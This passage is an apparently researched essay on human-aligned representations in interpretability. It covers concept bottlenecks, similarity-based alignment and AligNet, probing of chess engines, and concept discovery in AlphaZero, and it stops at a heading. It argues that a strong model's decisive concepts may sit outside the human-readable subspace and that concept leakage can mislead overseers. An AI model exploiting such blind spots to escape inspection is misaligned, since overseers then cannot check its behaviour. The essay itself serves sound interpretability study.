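# Do human-aligned representations put superhuman concepts out of reach of interpretability?

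## What is the worry about human-aligned representations?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained model reaches its outputs. This is hard because nobody writes a neural network's inner workings by hand. They form during training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers to improve the outputs. One proposal is to train the model so that its inner workings match concepts people already use, which would make them easier to read. The worry is that if a strong model has learned something no person knows, forcing this match may remove that knowledge or leave it in parts of the model that the match does not cover.

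### Representations, concepts and probes

A network that names the species of a bird from a photograph receives the photograph as pixel values, and each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. These numbers are called activations, and each list, treated as a vector, is a representation of the photograph. A list of 500 numbers is a point in a 500-dimensional space, so we can measure the distance between the representations of two photographs. If the representations of herons are close together and far from those of finches, later layers can easily tell the two apart.

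"Concept" is a looser word. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve some task and contains nothing irrelevant. In the paper's example, someone who understands what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds.

Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's representation. If z is the representation of a photograph and v is the "curved beak" direction, then v · z is a score that is high for a curlew and low for a sparrow. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this linear view as prevailing in the field. Schut and colleagues call it a strong assumption with a surprising amount of empirical support. It may not hold everywhere. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*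 (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) points to some evidence that language models represent certain concepts non-linearly.

To find the direction, a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) gives a widely used recipe, with striped textures as its example. For curved beaks, the researcher would run photographs of birds with curved beaks and a second set of random photographs through the network, record the activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier draws a flat boundary through the space, and v is the vector perpendicular to that boundary.

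Probes need carefully chosen data for a well-defined concept, and they detect correlations rather than causes, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns. A beak probe might do well because the network encodes the species, or the mudflats where curlews feed, even if the beak plays no part in the network's decision. A more basic restriction is that somebody has to label the photographs, so a probe can test only for a concept that somebody already has.

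### Two ways to align a model with people

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. Alignment in this sense concerns how a model represents things, not whether it pursues good goals.

One way to increase it is to fit the model's similarities to human similarity judgments. People see three pictures and pick the odd one out. Given a parrot, a duck and a green vase, most would presumably reject the vase, while a network that relies on colour may put the parrot next to the vase. The survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues sets out the mathematics. Training replaces each representation z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a vector, and the similarity s(i,j) of two pictures is the dot product of their new representations.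 The predicted probability that people keep pictures i and j together and reject k is

exp s(i,j) / (exp s(i,j) + exp s(i,k) + exp s(j,k)).

Training adjusts W and b to make the choices people made more probable, with a penalty that pulls W towards a plain rescaling of the original space. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) extended this approach in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They fitted a teacher model to human choices, used it to label many more triplets of images, and fine-tuned other vision models on those labels. Before fine-tuning, one standard model placed lizards near plants and fruits of similar texture, colour or background. Afterwards it placed them near other animals. The method changes the distances between images but doesn't label any directions, so the model may still have no labelled direction for "curved beak".

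The other way is to train named internal variables on human labels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) resizes one layer of a network so that it has exactly one unit per concept. Its bird data consist of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes for things like wing colour and beak shape. The network predicts the attributes, g(x), from a photograph x, then predicts the species, f(g(x)), from those attributes alone. In the joint version, training minimises the error on species plus λ times the error on attributes, so a larger λ gives more weight to agreement with the human labels. A user can overwrite any unit, for example by changing "curved beak" from yes to no, and this may change the predicted species.

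This should help interpretability for several reasons. A researcher who looks for human concepts only after training may not find them. When Koh and colleagues applied linear probes to an ordinary bird-classification network, the probes got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for the bottleneck models. Researchers can also overwrite a unit in a bottleneck model to answer what-if questions, such as whether a model that grades knee x-rays would still predict severe arthritis without the bone spur. The claim for the similarity method is more modest. Muttenthaler and colleagues present their aligned models as a step towards interpretable systems, but they measure only agreement with people and performance on tasks.

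Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue more generally in *Concept Alignment* (2024) that people and AI systems need common concepts before anyone can try to align values. An AI system can use the same word as people without having the same concept, and they cite a classifier that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. Even though language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, their representations do not necessarily align with familiar human concepts, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026).

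### What only machines know

So far, human concepts have been the target. Schut and colleagues ask what lies beyond them. They write H for human knowledge and M for machine knowledge, and here they use "knowledge" and "representational space" interchangeably. M∩H is the knowledge that people and machines share, H−M is the knowledge only people have, and M−H is the knowledge only machines have. For the bird network, the curved beak could belong to M∩H. Birdsong would belong to H−M, because photographs don't record sound. M−H might include a pattern in the feather edges that distinguishes two species but that no birdwatcher has noticed.

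Schut and colleagues complain that interpretability has tried to "shoehorn" M into M∩H, with limited success. A beak probe, for example, returns a beak score whatever else the network computes. They see the same bias in the study of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Human analysts studied its games and identified patterns such as early advances of the pawns at the edge of the board. This was useful, but it described M using concepts from H.

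They hypothesize that M−H is not empty, and they tested this in chess with four grandmasters as pupils. Superhuman play does not establish the hypothesis. They list three possible sources of such play: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. Only the last two count as superhuman knowledge in their sense, so a program could beat every living player by calculation alone without having any.

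Anwar and colleagues list the "concept mismatch" between AI and humans among the basic problems of interpretability. A model may rely on features that don't translate well into human concepts, and they think the concern is greatest where AI systems outperform people. They name two possible remedies. One is translation, which means finding general procedures for relating machine concepts to human ones. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), for instance, proposes inventing new words for machine concepts. The other is representational alignment, which they caution is hard to scale because it generally needs people in the training loop. The dilemma below applies only to representational alignment, which changes the model, whereas translation leaves the model as it is and brings people closer to it.

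### The dilemma

Call the directions that training has fitted to human judgments or labels the aligned subspace, and everything else in the representation the unaligned remainder. The argument then runs:

1. A strong model owes part of its performance to concepts in M−H. (Empirical.)
2. Human judgments and labels can express only concepts in H. (This follows from what H means.)
3. After alignment training, the model either still uses a given M−H concept or no longer does. (Logic.)
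4. If it no longer does, the model loses the performance that the concept supported. This is the first horn. (Empirical.)
5. If it still does, the concept sits in the unaligned remainder, and someone who inspects only the aligned subspace will not see it. This is the second horn. (Empirical.)
6. Overseers cannot assure the safety of a strong model if they cannot see the computation that decides its behaviour. (Partly empirical: it depends on what other checks they have.)
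7. Therefore human-aligned representations yield either a weaker model or one whose safety overseers cannot assure.

Step 3 applies to one concept at a time. A real model could lose some of its M−H concepts and keep others, and so have both drawbacks in part.

The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. In the bird task of Koh and colleagues, the ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the photographs and the joint bottleneck 19.9%. Two stricter versions, which did not let the species task reshape the concepts, got about 24% wrong. On knee x-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary one. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) reports a trade-off in preliminary experiments between alignment with those judgments and usefulness for other tasks. When the model saw only one labelled example of each class, the later method of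 Muttenthaler and colleagues improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons.

None of this is direct evidence about superhuman concepts, because people supplied the correct answers in these tasks too. If a network loses accuracy when it has to identify birds from 112 attributes, it may only be missing another attribute that birdwatchers could name.

The fifth premise is too simple because the named variables can also carry unnamed information, which researchers call concept leakage. The aligned subspace can therefore mislead people as well as leave information out. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), a study of the same bird photographs, describes several ways leakage can happen. The part of the model that predicts the species may bypass the concept scores, or read extra information from fine variation within them. The "curved beak" score may also depend on cues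 to the species elsewhere in the picture. If a person then corrects the score by looking at the beak, the rest of the network will still use it as though it reflected those other cues.

A concept that people lack can still leave a trace among the concepts they have, which somewhat weakens the premise. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which an unobserved concept makes the relations between known concepts contradict one another. It develops similarity measures that detect such contradictions where ordinary distance comparisons fail. An overseer could therefore learn that a concept is missing without learning what it is.

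### Three things "cap" may mean

Saying that human concepts "cap" a model can refer to any of three limits, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The worry may be about a limit on what the model can do, as in the first horn of the dilemma. If two species agree on all 112 attributes, a network that receives only the true attribute values cannot tell them apart, however long it trains.

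It may also mean a limit on what anyone can explain. Here the network does separate the two species, but it uses the unnoticed feather pattern, which an explanation based on the 112 attributes leaves out. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing whether a person has understood a machine concept by how well they predict its value on new examples. By that test, the limit moves when people learn. It would be permanent only for alien concepts, which no amount of effort could translate into human terms.

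The cap may instead be a limit on what overseers can check. A geneticist with a feather sample could confirm the species without knowing what the network had picked up, so overseers may be able to check an answer they can't explain. An overseer may also understand all 112 names and still approve a bad decision, because the "curved beak" score was tracking something else. The second horn by itself establishes only a limit on explanation, but the safety conclusion requires a limit on checking. The argument needs the sixth premise to get from the first to the second.

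## What does alignment training do to knowledge that people did not supply?

Alignment training corrects a model only on distinctions that people drew. Its effect on the rest of the representation depends on how the training works, especially on whether it keeps the model close to its starting point. If it does this well, much of the other structure seems to survive, though some of it shrinks. Performance can fall sharply when training lacks such a constraint.

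Most of the human answers come from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 photographs, each of a different kind of object, so no answer compares two members of the same kind. About 12,340 people gave 4.7 million answers about which of three photographs was the odd one out. The three photographs are also chosen at random, so people mostly answer by broad category rather than fine detail, as *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* points out. A pattern in the feather edges that people hadn't noticed would hardly affect these answers.

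### Why training shrinks an axis

Suppose a representation has three axes. Two of them record things people care about: whether the picture shows an animal, and whether the thing in it can fly. The third records a surface pattern that nobody has named. The parrot is at (1, 1, 1), the duck at (1, 1, 0) and the green vase at (0, 0, 1), since the vase happens to share the pattern. The dot products give the parrot and duck a similarity of 2, the parrot and vase 1, and the duck and vase 0. By the formula given earlier, the probability that people reject the vase is

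exp 2 / (exp 2 + exp 1 + exp 0) = 66.5%.

If people do reject the vase, training can improve the prediction by shrinking the third axis. Let W be diag(1, 1, 0.1), which multiplies the third axis by 0.1 and leaves the other two unchanged, and let b be zero. This lowers the similarity of the parrot and vase to 0.01 and raises the prediction to 78.6%. The similarity falls a hundredfold because W enters it twice. For pictures i and j, it is now zᵢᵀWᵀWzⱼ, and WᵀW is diag(1, 1, 0.01).

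Setting the third axis to zero would raise the prediction only a little further, to 78.7%. Nearly all the benefit comes from making the axis small, so even a weak penalty can stop training from removing it altogether.

### Erased, or only harder to read?

The map diag(1, 1, 0.1) loses no information, because multiplying the third axis by 10 restores the original. More generally, if W has an inverse, the original representation z can be recovered from the new representation z′ as z = W⁻¹(z′ − b). Any linear probe that worked on z therefore has an exact counterpart on z′.

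The map diag(1, 1, 0) is a projection that gives two photographs the same representation if they differ only in the surface pattern. No probe or later layer that works from the map's output can tell them apart.

Which of these maps training produces depends partly on the penalty. One penalty limits the size of W by adding λ times the sum of its squared entries to the training error. In the parrot example, this shrinks the third axis to zero, because the axis only makes the prediction worse and keeping it increases the penalty. The penalty described earlier instead pulls W towards a plain rescaling αI by adding λ‖W − αI‖², where α is the average of W's diagonal entries. If we hold the first two axes and α at 1, a λ of 0.012 leaves the third axis at about 0.1, and a λ of 0.1 leaves it at about 0.44. The third axis never reaches zero for any positive λ, because near zero, shrinking it further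 barely reduces the training error, while the penalty still pulls it towards α. A real representation has hundreds of axes and people disagree about many triplets, so a fitted map will be messier.

An invertible map can still do practical damage if noise enters after it. Say the surface pattern has a signal of 1, and later processing adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Before the map, the signal-to-noise ratio on the third axis is 1/0.05 = 20. Afterwards it is 0.1/0.05 = 2. If a later layer has to decide whether the pattern is present or absent, and the noise follows a normal distribution, it will almost never be wrong at a ratio of 20 but will be wrong about 16% of the time at a ratio of 2. The pattern is still readable, and averaging over four photographs of the same bird would cut the errors to about 2%. (Noise that was already in the representation shrinks together with the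 signal and makes no difference to the ratio.)

The pattern also becomes easy to ignore. For two pictures that were one unit apart on every axis, the pattern used to account for a third of the squared distance, and now accounts for 0.5%. A classifier that needs the pattern must give it ten times the weight. Many training methods penalise squared weights, so the penalty for using the pattern becomes a hundred times as large.

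### Alignment without a constraint

*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* compared several ways of fitting W on the same THINGS answers. One of them, which it calls the naive transform, penalises only the size of W. In one large version of CLIP, a family of models that learn from images and their captions, this transform raised agreement with people on the odd one out from 46.7% to 60.1%, where guessing would give 33.3%. But when a classifier had to learn new categories from five labelled examples of each, average accuracy fell from 67.7% to 47.6%. With two other CLIP models, it fell by about 12 and 20 points.

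The naive transform also rearranged small neighbourhoods. Among 50,000 ImageNet photographs, only 12.2% kept the same nearest neighbour.

The representation could be aligned with people without this damage. A second version, the gLocal transform, uses the pull towards αI and adds a term to preserve local structure. For each image, it converts the similarities to all other images into a probability distribution, once before the transform and once after, and penalises the difference between the two distributions. It reached 60.05% agreement, almost the same as the naive transform, while 76.3% of images kept their nearest neighbour and the five-example accuracy rose to 69.9%. Most of the protection for neighbourhoods came from the pull towards αI, which preserved 73.7% of nearest neighbours on its own.

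The paper also separated the ten directions along which the images vary most from the other 758. The gLocal representation resembled the naive one in the top ten but was closer to the original in the rest. So aligning a model with people's broad categories can reorganise a few large directions and leave most of the smaller ones roughly unchanged. Two of the CLIP models still lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points on the most fine-grained tests, a set of 100 object classes and a set of textures.

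The naive result doesn't prove erasure, because an invertible map could also produce it. If picture A is at the origin, B is half a unit away on the first axis and C is one unit away on the third, then B is A's nearest neighbour. Applying diag(1, 1, 0.1) leaves C only 0.1 away, so C becomes the nearest neighbour even though the map has erased nothing. The fall in accuracy is also ambiguous, because five examples may be too few for a classifier to learn to amplify a faint direction. The difference between shrinking and erasing knowledge hardly matters to someone who has to build a classifier from five examples, but it matters for the dilemma, because shrunken knowledge is still available to a later layer that has learned to amplify it.

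### AligNet, step by step

The linear transform changes only the output of a trained model. Retraining the whole model on human answers could change more of it, but Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, explain that THINGS has so few images that powerful vision models overfit to them and forget many of their earlier skills. When Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained two models this way, their ImageNet accuracy with one example per class fell below that of the original models in almost every setting.

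Muttenthaler and colleagues addressed this problem with AligNet, the teacher-and-student method introduced earlier, and published its final version in *Nature* in November 2025. The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a large model trained on images and text. They kept its weights fixed and fitted a map Wz + b to its 1,152-dimensional representations, while pulling W towards αI. Because people often disagree about the odd one out, the researchers used a statistical model of the THINGS answers to estimate how likely people were to make each choice, then trained the map to match those probabilities. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. The ceiling is 66.7% because people disagree with one another.

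Next they ran about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs through the teacher and sorted them into clusters of nearby points. They generated ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each triplet. Random triplets gave consistently worse results on one-example classification than triplets built from clusters.

Finally, they fine-tuned a range of student models to match the teacher's probabilities, which can change every weight in the student. The training adds the penalty λ‖θ* − θ‖², where θ* stands for the student's original weights and θ for its current ones, to keep the weights close to their original values. This penalty resembles the pull towards αI, but it doesn't offer the same protection, because a student is a non-linear network and a modest change in its weights can merge two representations that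 used to be distinct.

No person looked at any of the ten million triplets, so the students learn how the teacher itself represents ImageNet as well as the human adjustment to that representation. Muttenthaler and colleagues think this may explain why most students also matched human judgments more closely on fine distinctions, which the THINGS answers barely cover.

### Agreement at different levels

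To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out answers from 473 people in a dataset called Levels. The three pictures in a triplet come from three different categories, from two, or from just one. The table gives the lowest and highest agreement that seven students reached with people's majority answer.

| Pictures in the triplet | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Agreement among people |
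|---|---|---|---|
| Three categories | 35.5–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| One category | 40.8–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | 93.1–94.2% | 89.2% |

A student can score higher than the figure in the last column because that figure is how often a single person matches the majority of the others. The largest gains came on broad comparisons. Within a single category the gains were smaller, and DINOv1, which was trained on images without labels, didn't improve.

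The team also fitted the linear map to each student directly, without changing its weights. All seven students agreed more with people on broad comparisons, but five agreed less on comparisons within a category. The smallest image classifier's within-category agreement fell from 51.3% to 43.4%. This is what one would expect from shrinkage, and it happened even though the fit pulled the map towards αI. People can make the affected distinctions when asked, and distinctions that nobody can make would have been no better protected.

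Full AligNet training changes the geometry similarly. Photographs from the same category move closer together, and the first 5 to 15 directions account for a larger share of the variation between images, so the remaining directions must account for a smaller share. In the one student model that Muttenthaler and colleagues examined layer by layer, the change was weaker in the early layers and grew towards the output, so a distinction that fades in the final representation may still be clear in earlier layers.

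To see what had faded, they trained a comparison student with a teacher that had received no human adjustment, and looked for the pairs of photographs on which the two students disagreed most. The comparison student seemed to rely more on things like colour and style. Forty-nine people, told to ignore superficial visual features, then rated how similar the pairs were in content. Their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the aligned student and −0.12 with the comparison student. This is a success by the method's own standard, but a useful cue that nobody has recognised would presumably look superficial to people too.

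### What improved and what got worse

The aligned students did better overall on practical tasks. Besides the gains in one-example learning, all of them improved on benchmarks that train a classifier on some members of a category, such as certain dog breeds, and test it on others. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify, the gains reached 9.5 percentage points. Across six variants of the ImageNet test set, the average gain was 2.6 points.

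Muttenthaler and colleagues also report that alignment made some models worse on some tests. SigLIP students did slightly worse on noisy or blurred images and on drawings, sculptures and similar renditions. For SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, the effect on these ImageNet variants was negligible or even harmful. DINOv1 became significantly worse at matching human judgments of small distorted image patches, although it improved on another part of the same test. These losses are small, but a strong starting model seems to have less to gain from alignment, and the dilemma is about strong models.

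The comparison student, whose teacher had no human adjustment, kept most of the improvement in one-example learning. The aligned version had a small but statistically significant advantage over it. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning from a strong teacher through well-chosen triplets, rather than from human knowledge. The average result is also a poor guide to what is lost in alignment, because a gain from the teacher could hide a loss from the human adjustment.

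Another of their experiments gives some evidence that knowledge from before alignment survives it. They trained a model from scratch on AligNet's triplets alone. It did nearly as well as the other students on THINGS and on some of the tests with unfamiliar members of a category, but reached only about 27% on ImageNet from one example per class, compared with 56% for a pretrained SigLIP model of the same size. A model evidently can't learn everything a good vision model learns from the triplets alone. Since the aligned students still perform well on such tests, they must have kept a good deal of what they learned before alignment.

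### What human labels can't detect

As in the bird and x-ray tasks, people supplied the correct answers in almost all of these tests. Suppose a student loses its unnamed feather pattern. If the beak alone separates every pair of species in the test, accuracy stays the same. If two species differ only in the feather pattern, accuracy on those two falls, but a researcher sees only a few extra mistakes, not the concept behind them. If the pattern indicates something nobody has labelled, perhaps the bird's age, the loss won't appear in any score. A student can therefore do well on human labels whether it has kept every concept in M−H or lost many of them.

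Scores for agreement with people are even less informative, because a model can score well without any training in fine distinctions. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) trained networks to sort images into as few as eight broad classes. Their image similarities matched human judgments better than those of a network trained on fine-grained classes, in every semantic category of THINGS. The coarse networks may still encode details that their training never rewarded, but we can't tell from the agreement score.

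The benefit for interpretability seems to come from the same broad structure. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) showed people what a model's feature responds to and asked them to predict where it would activate in a new image. People did better with models whose broad categories resembled human ones, but agreement on fine-grained similarity did not predict their success. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) likewise reports that, across six vision models, interpretability correlated strongly with coarse agreement but not with performance on classification or segmentation. Both studies compare different models, so they don't establish that aligning a given model would make it easier to interpret. If it would, developers could align the broad categories and leave the fine distinctions unchanged.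 That would weaken the first horn of the dilemma, but the fine distinctions might be as hard to interpret as before.

A test on unfamiliar material is somewhat more informative. *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that vision models aligned with human perception largely kept their performance on other tasks, including ones that used medical images and frames from 3D environments. Ordinary similarity judgments contain little information about what matters in a medical scan, so this suggests that alignment can spare knowledge outside its own training data. But a medical benchmark still tests for conditions that medicine already recognises.

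Other studies compare models that differ in size or training, without aligning any of them. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models, longer training and stronger data augmentation generally improved classification but reduced agreement with human perception of image distortions. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger ImageNet models were more accurate but not consistently closer to human similarity judgments, although models trained on larger and more varied data were much closer. Changes that make a model more accurate can evidently also make it less like human perception. That is a reason to expect some loss from aligning a model with people, but neither study measured that loss.

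The nearest-neighbour counts and the comparison of the 758 smaller directions are the best evidence available because they need no human labels. But they describe geometry, and an invertible map can change geometry without erasing any information. A more direct test would try to reconstruct the original activations from the aligned ones, direction by direction, and see where the reconstruction fails. That still wouldn't show whether a surviving direction carried knowledge or noise. Finding out requires tasks where the right answer doesn't come from a person, such as chess, where the result of the game decides who played better.

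## Do chess engines hold concepts that grandmasters lack?

Chess engines probably do hold concepts that grandmasters lack, but the evidence is limited. In the main experiment, four of the world's best players chose AlphaZero's move more often after studying its solutions to a set of puzzles. They may have learned new concepts from it, learned to weigh familiar concepts differently, or simply learned to expect strange moves.

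AlphaZero learned only from its own games, so any human concepts in its network are there because they help it win.

### How far human concepts reach into AlphaZero

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then explores possible moves and replies, using the network to choose which lines to follow.

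*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) studied AlphaZero's network without the search. The researchers wrote each human concept as a function that assigns a number to any position. Some functions were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others came from the hand-written evaluation of the chess engine Stockfish 8 and scored things like king safety or piece mobility. For most concepts, the researchers trained a linear probe on every layer, at many stages of AlphaZero's training. They used 100,000 positions from human games to train each probe and 30,000 others to test it.

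The probes recovered many of the concepts, at least in part. For many concepts, scores stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, scores rose quickly through the first half of the network's layers and levelled off or fell in the later layers. The team also fitted a formula that predicts the network's estimate of the winner from piece counts alone. After 128,000 steps, its weights came close to the values that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen.

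Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the co-authors, examined games between successive versions of AlphaZero and could describe the differences in ordinary chess terms. The earliest version misjudged the value of pieces in complicated positions, and the next misjudged king safety. But the strongest version in those games had completed only 128,000 training steps, so his account may not cover what the network learned later.

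The levelling off matters more for M−H. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either select a move or compute features outside the researchers' list of concepts. When they broke the activations into recurring parts without using labels, most parts in the later layers remained unexplained. Those parts may include concepts that people lack, but this isn't evidence that they do, because grandmasters also know a great deal that isn't in Stockfish's formulas.

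A few human concepts became harder to predict from AlphaZero's activations as it improved. Stockfish's threat score first became more predictable and then less so, and after 100,000 training steps Stockfish's material score became less predictable from the later layers. AlphaZero may have moved away from human concepts, or it may have replaced a crude formula for threats with a better version of the same concept.

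*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) reports similar probing results for a version of AlphaZero that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. It also tested whether the program's play reflected the concepts, which probing alone cannot show.

### The decline in a transformer that doesn't search

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., NeurIPS 2025) reported a steeper decline in another kind of engine, a transformer, which is the type of network behind most language models. The engine has 270 million parameters and 18 layers, and it plays at grandmaster level without search.

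The researchers probed four of the layers for six human concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where enemy pawns can't easily drive a knight away. They drew their examples from 1,500 positions that experts had chosen to illustrate strategic ideas. The best probe's accuracy was around 80–85% in layers 2 to 5 for well-defined concepts. By layer 15 it was typically 50–65%, where guessing gives 50% if half of the positions show the concept.

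Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking, and they call those in the later layers alien. This is a stronger conclusion than their results support. They compare layers within a single model, and the later layers may differ because they have to choose the move. Comparing weaker and stronger networks would better test whether strength causes the divergence. AlphaZero's training history allows such a comparison, and it shows that many concepts became more readable with training, while a few later became less so.

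A low probe score may be due more to the probe than to the engine. One of the three probing methods, a small neural network that read all the activations in a layer, scored only 57–67% on ordinary chess, while the simplest method, which looked at a single point in the sequence, scored 77–86%. The neural probe had access to more information, so its lower scores are probably due to too little training data. And even if a concept is hard to read at layer 15, whatever replaced it may still be translatable into human terms.

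The same study used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are no help. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions. The best probe's accuracy on knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. Across all concepts and methods, the reported scores fell by 1.5 to 11.7 points, with an average of 7.6, although the paper's abstract gives the drop as 10–20%.

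Lomasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the engine relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract concepts. But the probes had also learned from ordinary positions, so they may have relied on details that accompany an outpost in ordinary chess and are missing in Chess960. Probes that learned from Chess960 alone often did no better, though 240 positions is very few for learning vectors with 1,024 dimensions. The engine also plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level, so its representations there can reveal little about superhuman knowledge.

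### Finding a concept that has no name

Probes need labels that people supply, so neither study could find a concept that people lack. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023) searched without labels, using AlphaZero's preferences between lines of play.

They began with positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, which means the stronger one should score about 61% in games between them. Whatever caused the disagreement must have entered the network late in training, so it is more likely to be advanced.

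For each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of an inferior one. The method looks for a vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

The constraint means that the concept must score at least as high all along the preferred line as along the inferior one. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero, so the concept depends on few activations. (In practice the inequalities need a margin, because a vector of zeros satisfies them as written.)

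Suppose the activations have three entries. Along the preferred line they are (1, 4, 2), (2, 4, 1) and (3, 5, 1), and along the inferior line they are (0, 4, 2), (1, 5, 1) and (1, 5, 3). The first entry is higher in the preferred line at every step, while the second and third are sometimes lower, so the vector (1, 0, 0) separates the lines using a single entry. A real layer in AlphaZero has up to 16,384 entries, and many vectors can separate two short lines. Schut and colleagues narrow the choice by adding inferior lines that branch off at later moves. They also reverse the inequality for cases where the preferred line is better because it avoids something.

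They searched two layers where AlphaZero's games seemed to contain more than human games. To measure this, they ran 17,184 positions from each source through AlphaZero's network and computed the rank, which is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. At layer 23, which helps to choose the move, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The ranks of the raw positions were nearly equal, at 728 and 730.

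Schut and colleagues treat rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts and take the result as evidence that M−H is not empty. The comparison shows that AlphaZero's games reach positions that the network represents in more varied ways. This is weak evidence because a grandmaster might understand such a position and still never reach it in a game. Schut and colleagues note that people play competitively and may exploit an opponent's tiredness or lack of time, whereas AlphaZero learned to play the best move.

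### Two filters

Most of the vectors were of little use because they represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position, so the researchers used two filters.

The first tested whether another AI system could learn the concept. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than one in five of the concept's example positions. The researchers trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of the pupil on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Concept examples worked much better, and 50 passes through a small set of them achieved what would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training.

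This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, which the paper attributes to the rule for choosing the pupil. Many of the vectors may also not have been general concepts in the first place, so the figure doesn't mean that 97.6% of AlphaZero's concepts are impossible to teach. The pupils that studied concept examples also improved more on random positions than those that had studied random positions, so the examples may have been good teaching material in general, regardless of the concept they illustrated.

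The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers extracted the main directions of variation from the human games and from AlphaZero's games, then tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set of directions. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

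The comparison favours AlphaZero because the vectors came from its games. A concept that every grandmaster knows could pass this test if AlphaZero uses it in positions that people rarely reach.

### Four grandmasters

Four players who had all held world championship titles then studied the surviving concepts. Each player studied three or four concepts that the others did not, 13 in all. They first chose moves in four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or last phase, and the players were not told which concept a puzzle illustrated.

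| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The published table gives the last score as 7 out of 15, but only 7 out of 16 is consistent with the 6-point gain printed beside it. The totals are simple sums.

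All four grandmasters improved, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. Treating the puzzles as independent, the 21-point rise has a 95% interval from about 3 to 39 points. The true interval is probably wider, because results on puzzles about the same concept tend to be correlated. The first grandmaster, who started at zero and so could not have done worse, accounts for five of the eleven extra solutions. The other three together went from 13 to 19 out of 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

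Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as lopsided as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number scores with eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles can't produce one below about 0.32. With a standard error of 0.32, the gain would still be distinguishable from zero, but its confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles out of four.

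### What one grandmaster learned

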